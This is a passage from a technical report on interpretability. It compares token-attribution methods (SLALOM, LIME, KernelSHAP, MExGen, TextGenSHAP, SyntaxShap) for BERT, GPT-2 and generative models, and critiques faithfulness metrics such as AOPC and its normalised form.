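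If an empty text scores 0, the Shapley values are 1.658 for "great" and −0.142 for "the". The negative score describes the net effect of "the" but does not show that "the" is slightly positive on its own. SLALOM separates these two facts by giving each token a value and an importance. Leemann and colleagues found the same pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value and a very low importance.

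There are two ways to fit SLALOM. The faster version, SLALOM-eff, queries the model on random pairs of tokens from the text. These inputs are quick to process but very unlike a review, so the scores may reflect how the model handles fragments. The other version, SLALOM-fidel, deletes up to five random tokens from the full text and fits the values and importances to the results, alternating between the two.

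For tests that require a single ranking, Leemann and colleagues combine the scores as $u_i e^{s_i}$, which gives 5.44 for "great" and 0.2 for "the". They derive this formula from how the output changes when a token's weight falls slightly. The exact result is $\alpha_i(u_i-F)$, or 0.354 for "great" and −0.354 for "the". Their last step drops the $-F$, so the simplified score for "the" is positive even though removing the word raises the output. The two formulas rank tokens the same way when $F$ is close to zero, but not necessarily when the model is confident.

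A more basic limit of SLALOM is that its output is a weighted average of token values, so it can never fall outside their range. In the earlier example "not very good", the log odds for the single words were −0.5, 0 and 2, so a SLALOM model that matches them cannot reach the 2.5 for "very good" or the −1 for "not good". SLALOM also ignores word order. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases. It models how attention is divided among tokens, but not how one word changes the meaning of another.

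### How well the surrogates fit

Leemann and colleagues fitted each surrogate to the outputs of the transformers trained on the ten-word rule, using 10,000 new texts of the same kind. These texts resemble the training data, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the repeated-word test. The table gives the mean squared error in log odds, multiplied by 100.

| Layers | GPT-2, linear | GPT-2, SLALOM | BERT, linear | BERT, SLALOM |
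|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.31 | 16.92 | 26.33 | 7.34 |
| 2 | 24.81 | 22.17 | 28.43 | 9.92 |
| 6 | 32.66 | 21.59 | 50.82 | 23.99 |
| 12 | 25.74 | 20.25 | 44.58 | 18.77 |

SLALOM fits better in every row, even though an additive rule generated the data. It has about twice as many parameters as the linear surrogate, which gives it some advantage, but the difference is only ten parameters for 10,000 texts.

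SLALOM removes 53% to 72% of the linear surrogate's error on BERT, but only 11% to 34% on GPT-2. Competition for attention thus seems to account for most of BERT's departure from a sum, but only a small part of GPT-2's. Word order might explain some of GPT-2's remaining error, since the causal mask treats early and late tokens differently and SLALOM does not, but the experiment did not test this.

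Leemann and colleagues also fitted an additive model with a separate weight for each word at each position. Its errors were even higher, at 54.36 for the 12-layer GPT-2 and 51.38 for the 12-layer BERT. The increase probably comes from the penalty on the model's 300 weights, which Leemann and colleagues added because the fit was otherwise numerically unstable. The additive form cannot explain the increase, because the linear surrogate is a special case of this model.

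In absolute terms, the linear surrogate's errors are smaller than one might expect from the theorem. At 12 layers, its typical error is about 0.5 in log odds for GPT-2 and 0.7 for BERT. The true log odds of these texts have a variance of about 5.6. If the models' outputs vary about as much, the surrogate leaves 5% of the variance unexplained for GPT-2 and 8% for BERT. A model can be close to additive on the texts it normally processes even if it returns the same output for the word "perfect" once as for "perfect" repeated ten times.

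The results on real reviews favour SLALOM more strongly. Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens and used each method's scores to predict the change in output. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the model's layers. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other additive methods had similar errors, which Leemann and colleagues suggest may be close to the best a linear surrogate can achieve.

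The comparison cannot establish that limit, because the methods were fitted to different copies of the texts. SLALOM-fidel was fitted to copies with up to five tokens missing, which is half the range of the test, while LIME and KernelSHAP were also fitted to copies with most of the text missing. In the averaging example, that difference alone made one additive surrogate's prediction for a single deletion more than five times too large, while another's was accurate. A fairer control would be a linear surrogate fitted to the same copies as SLALOM-fidel. Without one, the 70% combines the benefits of a better surrogate and more relevant training data.

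### Why the misfit does not single out causal models

The theorem applies to both GPT-2 and BERT, so the poor fit of an additive model cannot alone explain a failure that occurs only on causal models. The measured errors do not explain it either, because the linear surrogate had a larger error on BERT than on GPT-2 at every depth, yet LIME ranked tokens much better for BERT on film reviews.

The errors of 44.58 for BERT and 25.74 for GPT-2 also do not show that BERT is less additive. The 12-layer BERT result has a wide margin of ±13.15, compared with ±4.18 for GPT-2. Squared error also depends on the scale of the outputs. If one classifier's log odds are twice another's on every text, both assign the same labels, but the same relative misfit produces four times the squared error. BERT's outputs would need to be spread only 32% more widely than GPT-2's to account for the whole difference.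 Dividing each error by the variance of that model's outputs, as $R^2$ does, would remove this effect.

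## What is explained when the model generates text

LIME and KernelSHAP need one number, $v(S)$, for each altered copy of the input. A sentiment classifier supplies it directly, as the probability or log odds of "positive". A model that writes text returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token answers. The user has to reduce this output to a single number before either method can run, and how they do so affects which words score highest.

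### Four ways to get one number

In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". They explain the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

The simplest quantity to explain is the probability of the next token. In this answer that token is "playing", which could also begin "playing the piano", so explaining its probability would reveal little about golf. The scale also matters, as it does with a classifier. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is larger than one from 0.001 to 0.01 in probability, but smaller in log-probability (0.7 against 2.3).

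To cover the whole answer, the user can hold its text fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$v(S)=\log p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x_S$ is the altered prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the original answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The software gives the model the original answer instead of having it generate a new one, and records the probability the model assigns to each $y_t$ given $x_S$ and $y_{<t}$.

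Miglani and colleagues computed sampled Shapley values for five features of the prompt, comparing each feature with alternatives such as another city or occupation. One score exceeds 1, so the scores must be effects on log-probabilities. The last column below is the sum of the unrounded scores for the three hobbies.

| Feature | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
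| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" has the highest score for golf, but "lawyer" has the highest for the three hobbies together. The city makes golf more likely and the other two hobbies less likely, so its effects cancel. Adding the columns is valid because the Shapley value of a sum of outputs is the sum of their Shapley values. This total leaves out "playing", "and" and the punctuation.

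A contrastive explanation explains why the model produced one answer rather than a particular alternative. The quantity explained is the difference between their log-probabilities, such as $\log p(\text{golf})-\log p(\text{tennis})$ after "playing". Suppose "Palm Coast" scored 1.00 for tennis and "lawyer" scored 0.30 (both invented). The contrastive scores would then be 0.08 for "Palm Coast" and 0.46 for "lawyer". "Palm Coast" would favour both sports about equally, while "lawyer" would favour golf over tennis. A two-class classifier's log odds are already a contrast between "positive" and "negative", but a text generator has no obvious alternative, so the user must pick one.

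The remaining option is to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. This can give very different results from scoring a fixed answer. Suppose replacing a word lowers the probability of "playing" from 0.31 to 0.29, so that "reading" is now slightly more probable than "playing". A model that always takes the most probable token will start with "reading" and may list entirely different hobbies, although the log-probability of "playing" has fallen by only 0.07. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is six times as large on the log scale but leaves the first word unchanged.

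In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model a text labelled "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model repeated the year as a question, then answered it and commented on the grammar. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the response began "The answer is 1997." Both responses gave the same date, so a measure of similarity in wording would register a change that a measure of factual content might not.

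### How Captum runs LIME and KernelSHAP on a generator

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, holds the answer fixed. The user writes a template with a slot for each feature and gives each slot a replacement, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". For each coalition, or combination of present and absent features, Captum fills in the template to make a complete prompt. It then computes the log-probability of the answer and passes it to LIME or KernelSHAP. Five features have only 32 coalitions, few enough to query them all.

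The scores measure the effect of living in Palm Coast instead of Seattle, not the effect of having no city. Replacing only "Palm" would produce a city that does not exist, and changing the city without the state would put Seattle in Florida. Miglani and colleagues therefore let users combine several tokens into one feature or group related features, such as city and state.

According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, LIME and KernelSHAP return scores only for the full answer, not for each of its tokens, so neither could produce the separate hobby columns above in one run. To explain golf alone, a user would have to supply "playing golf" as the answer. The default target is the log-probability, but users can choose the plain probability instead.

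If the user supplies no answer, the model generates one. By default, Captum limits this answer to 25 tokens and turns off random sampling. In Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, Llama 2 continues the same prompt with "travel, golf, and hiking. Dave is a". An explanation of that whole text would combine the prompt's influence on the hobbies with its influence on the start of an unrelated sentence.

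The interface also requires a model that can generate text. In a forum post, *Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?*, a user reports an error after passing the interface a BERT multiple-choice model, which lacks the generation function. Comparing BERT and GPT-2 in Captum may therefore involve two interfaces and two kinds of output, a class score for BERT and the log-probability of a text for GPT-2.

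### Scoring regenerated text

Many commercial models return only text, which rules out log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address this in a framework called MExGen. They use the term scalarizer for any function that turns the model's output into one number. Their log-probability scalarizer averages over the answer's tokens where Captum adds them up, which changes the size of the Shapley values but not their ranking. Their other scalarizers compare the regenerated text with the original:

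- Sim and BERTScore measure similarity using vectors from a language model.
- BARTScore and SUMM use a second model to estimate how probable the original text is, given the new one.
- Log NLI gives the log odds that the original text implies the new one.

The choice of scalarizer has a large effect on the rankings, even when the model and attribution method stay the same. For DistilBART, an encoder-decoder model that summarises news, the rankings from the five text-only scalarizers correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only at 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability rankings. For Flan-T5-Large, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the corresponding ranges were 0.77 to 0.89 and 0.44 to 0.47.

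Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available, because its rankings performed well whichever scalarizer they used for testing. Of the scalarizers that work without it, BERTScore came closest to it on DistilBART.

### From coarse units to fine ones

Summaries and answers often draw on long documents, where scoring every word would take too many queries. MExGen first scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the text again. Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 25 words and the method makes ten queries per unit. Scoring all 500 words would take 5,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and scoring the 68 units left after splitting the top two into words takes another 680. However, an important word in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

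MExGen can use several attribution methods. C-LIME, its version of LIME, typically makes five or ten queries per unit and removes only a few units at a time, so the altered texts stay close to the original. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from changes to a unit and its neighbours. The simplest option, leave-one-out, deletes one unit at a time and fits no surrogate.

To test the methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Higher values in the table are better. Partition, SHAP's default for text, received at least as many queries as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

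| Task | Model | Input attention | Test scalarizer | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | Bidirectional | Log-probability | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | Bidirectional | SUMM | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama 3 8B | Causal | SUMM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | Bidirectional | Log-probability | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
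| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | Bidirectional | SUMM | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 8B | Causal | SUMM | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | Bidirectional | Log-probability | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | Causal | SUMM | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are summarisation tasks, and SQuAD consists of questions about a paragraph. All three MExGen methods beat Partition in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out is never more than 2.5 points behind C-LIME, so most of the gain probably comes from the choice of units and from staying close to the original text, not from the surrogate.

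On DistilBART, C-LIME also clearly beat Captum's LIME, which used the same units and at least as many queries. DistilBART reads its input bidirectionally, so causal attention to the input cannot explain LIME's weaker result there. The study has no LIME result for Flan-T5-Large because Captum's version did not support that model.

Human judgements partly disagreed with the automated tests. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company, 57% thought BERTScore explained DistilBART's summaries more faithfully, while 35% favoured log-probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two performed almost equally in the deletion test. These ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

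### Explaining answers that nobody specified

A fixed answer excludes any other answer that the model might give to an altered prompt. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, instead collect the answers as they appear. They treat each input token as a voter and each generated answer as a candidate. The score of token $i$ for answer $y$ is

$$\phi_i(y)=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;p(y\mid x_{S\cup\{i\}})-p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

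where $S$ is a random coalition without $i$, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights or a simpler rule. In the simplest case, the answer that the model writes counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. If adding "Palm Coast" to a coalition changes the answer from "cooking" to "golf", the city earns credit for "golf". It gets no negative score for "cooking", because the formula ignores decreases. It also earns nothing in this case for making "golf" more probable if the written answer stays the same.

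For long inputs, TextGenSHAP first scores whole documents, then the sentences in the important documents, then the words in the important sentences. It also keeps a tree of all the answers so far and checks in one decoder pass whether each new answer is among them. Most are, and the model generates only the rest token by token.

Enouen and colleagues timed Shapley explanations for two T5 models with ten documents as input. Ordinary Shapley sampling took 12 to 20 hours per example with 100 random orders. TextGenSHAP reduced that to about an hour or less, and with ten orders it took five minutes on the larger model. Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that encodes each document separately, can save more time. Removing one document leaves the vectors of the others unchanged, so the software can reuse them and compute document scores in less than ten seconds.

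The evidence for the quality of the scores is less direct. Using them to reorder search results on the Natural Questions dataset raised a summary measure of recall from 84.2 to 88.5, but ordering by attention weights reached 88.4. On another dataset, MIRACL, recall with the original labels fell from 80.2 to 77.3. The researchers attribute this drop to missing relevance labels, and the scores improved recall when extra labels generated by T5 were included.

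### Letting grammar choose the coalitions

SyntaxShap, the grammar-based variant of SHAP, explains the probability of the next token. It arranges the sentence as a dependency tree, with the main verb at the top and each word below the word it depends on. In "Dave lives in Palm Coast", "lives" is at the top, "Dave" and "in" are on the second level, "Coast" is on the third and "Palm" is on the fourth. A coalition can include a word only if it also includes every word on the levels above it.

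To score "Coast", SyntaxShap averages the effect of adding it to five coalitions: the empty one, "lives", "Dave lives", "lives in" and "Dave lives in". An ordinary Shapley value would use all 16 coalitions of the other four words. Using only five takes fewer queries, but none of the five includes "Palm", so the method never measures what "Coast" adds to "Palm". The scores also do not sum to the model's output. A weighted version divides each word's score by the word's level in the tree.

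Amara and colleagues tested the scores on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by keeping only the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how much the probabilities of the original ten most likely next tokens fell. A smaller drop is better.

| Method | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.572 | 0.578 | 0.711 | 0.657 |
| LIME | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.689 | 0.660 |
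| Partition | 0.546 | 0.551 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.786 | 0.723 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.638 | 0.612 |

SyntaxShap beats LIME and Partition on both GPT-2 and Mistral. Sampled Shapley values and leave-one-out beat SyntaxShap on GPT-2 but do worse than random scores on Mistral, although both models are causal and the task is the same. LIME is about as good as random scores on either model. Testing Shapley values on only one of these models would therefore give a misleading picture of how well they work on causal models.

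A weakness of the measure is that it adds up rises and falls in probability, which can cancel out. In a second experiment, on 22 sentences where Mistral's prediction did not reflect a negation, SyntaxShap still ranked the negation as the most important word more than 80% of the time. Amara and colleagues conclude that Mistral's reasoning differs from human expectations, but SyntaxShap's scores could also be wrong.

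### What an explanation costs

With open models, researchers commonly explain the probability of a fixed response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* fits one linear surrogate per response, or per sentence of a longer response, using between 32 and 256 altered inputs. Its own method, AT2, learns once how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, after which each explanation takes less than half a pass. Beyond about 2,000 explanations, AT2 needs fewer passes in total than surrogates that use 32 passes each. Its results are about as good as those of the separate surrogates, but it needs access to attention weights.

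To score a prompt token, Shilpika and colleagues compare the response's probability with its average over every vocabulary token that could take the same place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. Scoring a whole 20-token prompt this way takes about a million altered prompts for GPT-2. In tests on six causal models and seven prompts, the method usually performed better than, or close to, LIME and four other methods. They suggest using only the most likely replacements to reduce computation.

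### Effects of generation and effects of causal attention

T5 helps separate two explanations for difficulties with GPT-2, since it writes text like GPT-2 but reads its input bidirectionally, like BERT.

| Property | GPT-2 as a classifier | GPT-2 writing text | T5 writing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user must choose which text to explain | No | Yes | Yes |
| An altered input can change the whole continuation | No | Yes | Yes |
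| Deleting the last input token moves the readout | Yes | Yes | No |
| An input token's vector can depend on later input tokens | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows follow from the task of generating text. Log-probability and text similarity correlate weakly on Flan-T5-Large, which confirms that the choice of target matters even when the model reads its input bidirectionally.

The last two rows follow from causal attention. Deleting "include" from the end of the example prompt makes GPT-2 predict "playing" from the position of "interests", whereas T5's decoder always begins at its own start position. Many uses of causal generators also avoid this problem by keeping the end of the prompt fixed. Captum's template keeps "include" in every prompt, and a question or instruction placed after a document can stay in place while the software removes parts of the document.

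The MExGen results do not show a consistent disadvantage for causal attention. On XSUM, with the same scalarizer, C-LIME leads Partition by 3.5 points for the encoder-decoder Flan-UL2 and by 2.2 for the causal Llama 3. On CNN/Daily Mail, it trails Partition by 1.1 points for Flan-UL2 and leads by 4.3 for Llama 3. The two models also differ in size and training.

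## How explanations are tested, and whether the scores compare across models

Researchers typically check faithfulness with deletion tests like the one behind the MExGen results. If an attribution correctly identifies the most important tokens, removing those tokens first should change the output quickly. The test has several versions, and a high score indicates a more faithful attribution in some but a less faithful one in others.

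### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two curves

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two measures that are now standard. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain. A small fall is good, so a low sufficiency score confusingly means that the tokens were sufficient.

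Both measures depend on how many tokens count as highest-scoring. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids a single cut-off by averaging over many. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens and a removal order $r$,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_{1:i})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x\setminus r_{1:i}$ is the text without the first $i$ tokens in the order. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring first gives sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues used only five cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens), so their values differ from those of studies that remove one token at a time.

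Suppose model A gives the review "Warm, funny, clever, moving" an output of 1.0, made up of 0.2 for "warm", 0.3 for "funny", 0.1 for "clever" and 0.4 for "moving". The weights come from *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025), and the review was written for this report. Removing the words one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average of these totals, 0.75, is the comprehensiveness. In the opposite order the totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and their average, 0.50, is the sufficiency.

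A deletion curve plots the output itself as words are removed from most to least important, here 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and restores the words in the same order, giving 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Insertion uses the same partial copies of the text as the sufficiency test, in reverse order, so the two measures contain almost the same information.

The directions reverse if the curve shows how often the predicted class has changed instead of its probability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) plots its curves this way.

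| Measure | Order | Quantity | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove highest-scoring first | Fall in output | High |
| Sufficiency | Remove lowest-scoring first | Fall in output | Low |
| Deletion curve | Remove highest-scoring first | Class probability | Low |
| Insertion curve | Restore highest-scoring first | Class probability | High |
| Deletion curve | Remove highest-scoring first | Frequency of a changed class | High |
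| Insertion curve | Restore highest-scoring first | Frequency of a changed class | Low |

These measures do not always rank attributions the same way. Another measure is the share of tokens that must be removed before the predicted class changes. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, the attributions that do best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency. Redundancy is one possible reason. If a review contains five words of praise, keeping just one may be enough to preserve the decision, so all five may have to be removed to change it.

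### When the test repeats the explainer's alterations

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate the effect of removing tokens, which is also what these tests measure. Edin and colleagues cite earlier critics who consider such a test an attribution method in its own right. A good result may therefore show only that the explainer resembles the test. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which blanks one token at a time and records the effect. They argue that, in theory, it should set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests based on probability.

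*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) tested explanations of a BERT classifier of newsgroup posts by replacing words with padding. Comprehensiveness was 0.887 for Shapley values, 0.688 for LIME, 0.435 for attention weights and 0.216 for integrated gradients. Lu and Ma conclude that the two perturbation methods, Shapley values and LIME, are more faithful. Critics would also expect this pattern, because the test may favour methods that perturb the input as it does.

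Another result suggests that the test is not entirely circular. GPT-4 was given only the text and its label and asked to pick the influential words, and its choices scored 0.585. It never queried the classifier, so it could not have benefited from using the same alterations as the test.

Circularity is a bigger problem when the replacement rule disturbs one architecture more than another. Suppose that, in a faulty version of model A, the replacement for "clever" lowers the output by an extra 0.5. An explainer using the same rule gives "clever" a score of 0.6 and ranks it first. The test measures falls of 0.6, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, for a comprehensiveness of 1.10. The ranking that was correct for the original model would get 0.875, so the explainer does better on the test because its ranking reflects the artefact.

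The explainer also scores higher on comprehensiveness for the faulty model than for the original (1.10 against 0.75), which would suggest that the faulty model is easier to explain. Its sufficiency is worse for the faulty model (0.775 against 0.50), which would suggest the opposite, so a study that reported only one measure could reach either conclusion.

Edin and colleagues tested one GPT-2 classifier, trained on SNLI sentence pairs, and replaced removed tokens with the end-of-document token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency came out about the same, so removing the tokens ranked least important did about as much damage as removing those ranked most important. They suspect that an end-of-document token in mid-sentence makes the input out-of-distribution wherever it appears. If so, even a perfect attribution could score poorly with this replacement method.

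Using one replacement rule to compute the scores and another to test them would reduce the circularity, but it would not help if both rules disturb the same model.

### Why each model has its own range

Even with a harmless replacement rule, AOPC scores for two models may not be comparable. Suppose model B also gives the four-word review an output of 1.0, but with weights of 0 for "warm", 0.1 for "funny", 0.7 for "clever" and 0.2 for "moving".

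| Model and ranking | Total falls | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct ranking | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B, correct ranking | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B, "moving" wrongly ranked above "clever" | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.775 |

A wrong ranking for model B can score higher than the correct one for model A, because B relies mainly on one word. Possible scores range from 0.50 to 0.75 for A and from 0.35 to 0.90 for B.

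Interactions between words also shift the range of possible scores. Edin and colleagues compare two further models. Applied to this review, Model C would give 0.7 if the text contains "warm" or "funny", plus 0.3 if it contains "clever" or "moving". Model D would give the same amounts only if the text contains both words of the pair. Comprehensiveness can range from 0.325 to 0.60 for C and from 0.65 to 0.925 for D, so the worst possible ranking for D scores higher than the best possible ranking for C.

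A random baseline helps, but it is not enough, because it gives a reference point within the range of scores but not the range's width. Random rankings average 0.625 for both A and B, yet the wrong ranking for B scores 0.15 above that average, while the correct ranking for A scores only 0.125 above it.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, Edin and colleagues found an average upper limit of about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Both models are bidirectional, so AOPC can differ widely between models with the same attention pattern.

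### Normalising the scores

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could achieve for each model and text, and rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{lower}}{\mathrm{upper}-\mathrm{lower}}$$

Both correct rankings in the table above now score 1, and the wrong ranking for model B scores 0.77.

Finding the exact limits by trying every order is practical only for very short texts, since 12 words have 479 million orders. For longer texts, beam search builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, and a text with 100 features took about a minute on BERT. On AG News, the search had to keep 1,000.

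They applied this to twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation. A value of 1 means no pair changed order, and 0.43 means about 28% of pairs did.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
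|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising AOPC changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods in every comparison except sufficiency on SNLI. Plain AOPC is therefore reasonably safe for comparing LIME with KernelSHAP on one model, but not for comparing LIME's performance on BERT and GPT-2. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared AOPC across models. One is by Hase and colleagues, so the lower scores for LIME on models trained on incomplete texts may partly reflect a change in the range of possible scores.

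Normalisation did not remove every difference between models. With the best method, DecompX, normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that this RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but did not test this.

Rescaling also cannot fix a bad replacement rule, because the search for the limits uses the same altered texts. SNLI was the only dataset with a GPT-2 model, and that model had the problem with end-of-document tokens. The study is strong evidence against comparing raw scores, but it provides little evidence about whether causal models are harder to explain.

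### Counting the edits needed to change a prediction

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) avoid gaps in the test by having a second model, the editor, fill them with fluent text. They train the editor, itself a causal model, to complete masked texts so that they fit a given label. The test then has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens of a text with the attribution method.
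2. Mask the top 10%.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the class that the classifier considers second most likely.
4. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

With a good attribution, the editor should need fewer edits to change the prediction, because it can target the tokens that matter. Texts whose prediction never changes count as 50%.

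Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of the causal model Gemma-2b on 200 texts per dataset. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the mean percentage of tokens masked, averaged here over the study's three editors. Lower is better. "Gradient norm" scores a token by how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the token's vector, and "erasure" sets each token's vector to zero in turn.

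| Gemma version | Dataset | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | SST-2 | 33.5 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned | IMDB | 30.6 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned | AG News | 44.0 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-following | SST-2 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-following | IMDB | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-following | AG News | 44.5 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.1 |

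On the fine-tuned models, KernelSHAP was no better than random. It ranked fifth of the study's six methods on SST-2 and last on the other two datasets. The editors changed about 21% of the SST-2 predictions using KernelSHAP's rankings, compared with 68% using gradient norm's. KernelSHAP did slightly better than random on the instruction-following model, but its narrow lead on AG News came from one editor.

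This is weaker evidence than it seems that KernelSHAP fails on causal models. Erasure also alters the input, and it did much better on the same fine-tuned classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB, so the causal mask doesn't make every method that alters tokens fail. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also don't state how many queries KernelSHAP used, and too few would leave its scores mostly noise.

The paper's method of contrasting two classes may also have damaged KernelSHAP's rankings. It divides the scores for the predicted class and the scores for the alternative by the overall size of each set, then subtracts one set from the other. Suppose two tokens score 4 and 3 for the predicted class and 0.5 and 0 for the alternative. Plain subtraction gives 3.5 and 3, which are the correct contrastive Shapley values if the original scores are exact. Dividing first, by 5 and 0.5, gives −0.2 and 0.6, which reverses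 the ranking. Integrated gradients scores were contrasted the same way and also did no better than random on the fine-tuned models.

The editors kept the test inputs fluent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if Gemma gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. When KernelSHAP chose which tokens to alter in SST-2, 81.4% of texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model after deletion, 98.5% with mask tokens and 74.1% with hidden attention, but at most 6.4% after editing. For the fine-tuned model, the share was no more than 1.3% under any rule. That model may tolerate missing tokens, or fine-tuning may have weakened its ability to recognise unusual text.

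The attribution methods ranked similarly under every replacement rule for the fine-tuned model, but for the instruction-following model the rankings agreed well only among the three editors. A test that suits a causal classifier may therefore not suit a causal model used through a prompt.

The edited text contains no gaps or special symbols, so the same test could run on BERT, although this study included no bidirectional model. However, an editor may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, and an attribution may score well by selecting places that are easy to rewrite rather than words the classifier relied on.

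### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan found a different fault in the soft measures that Zhao and Shan used to test ReAGent. The sufficiency version keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures

$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

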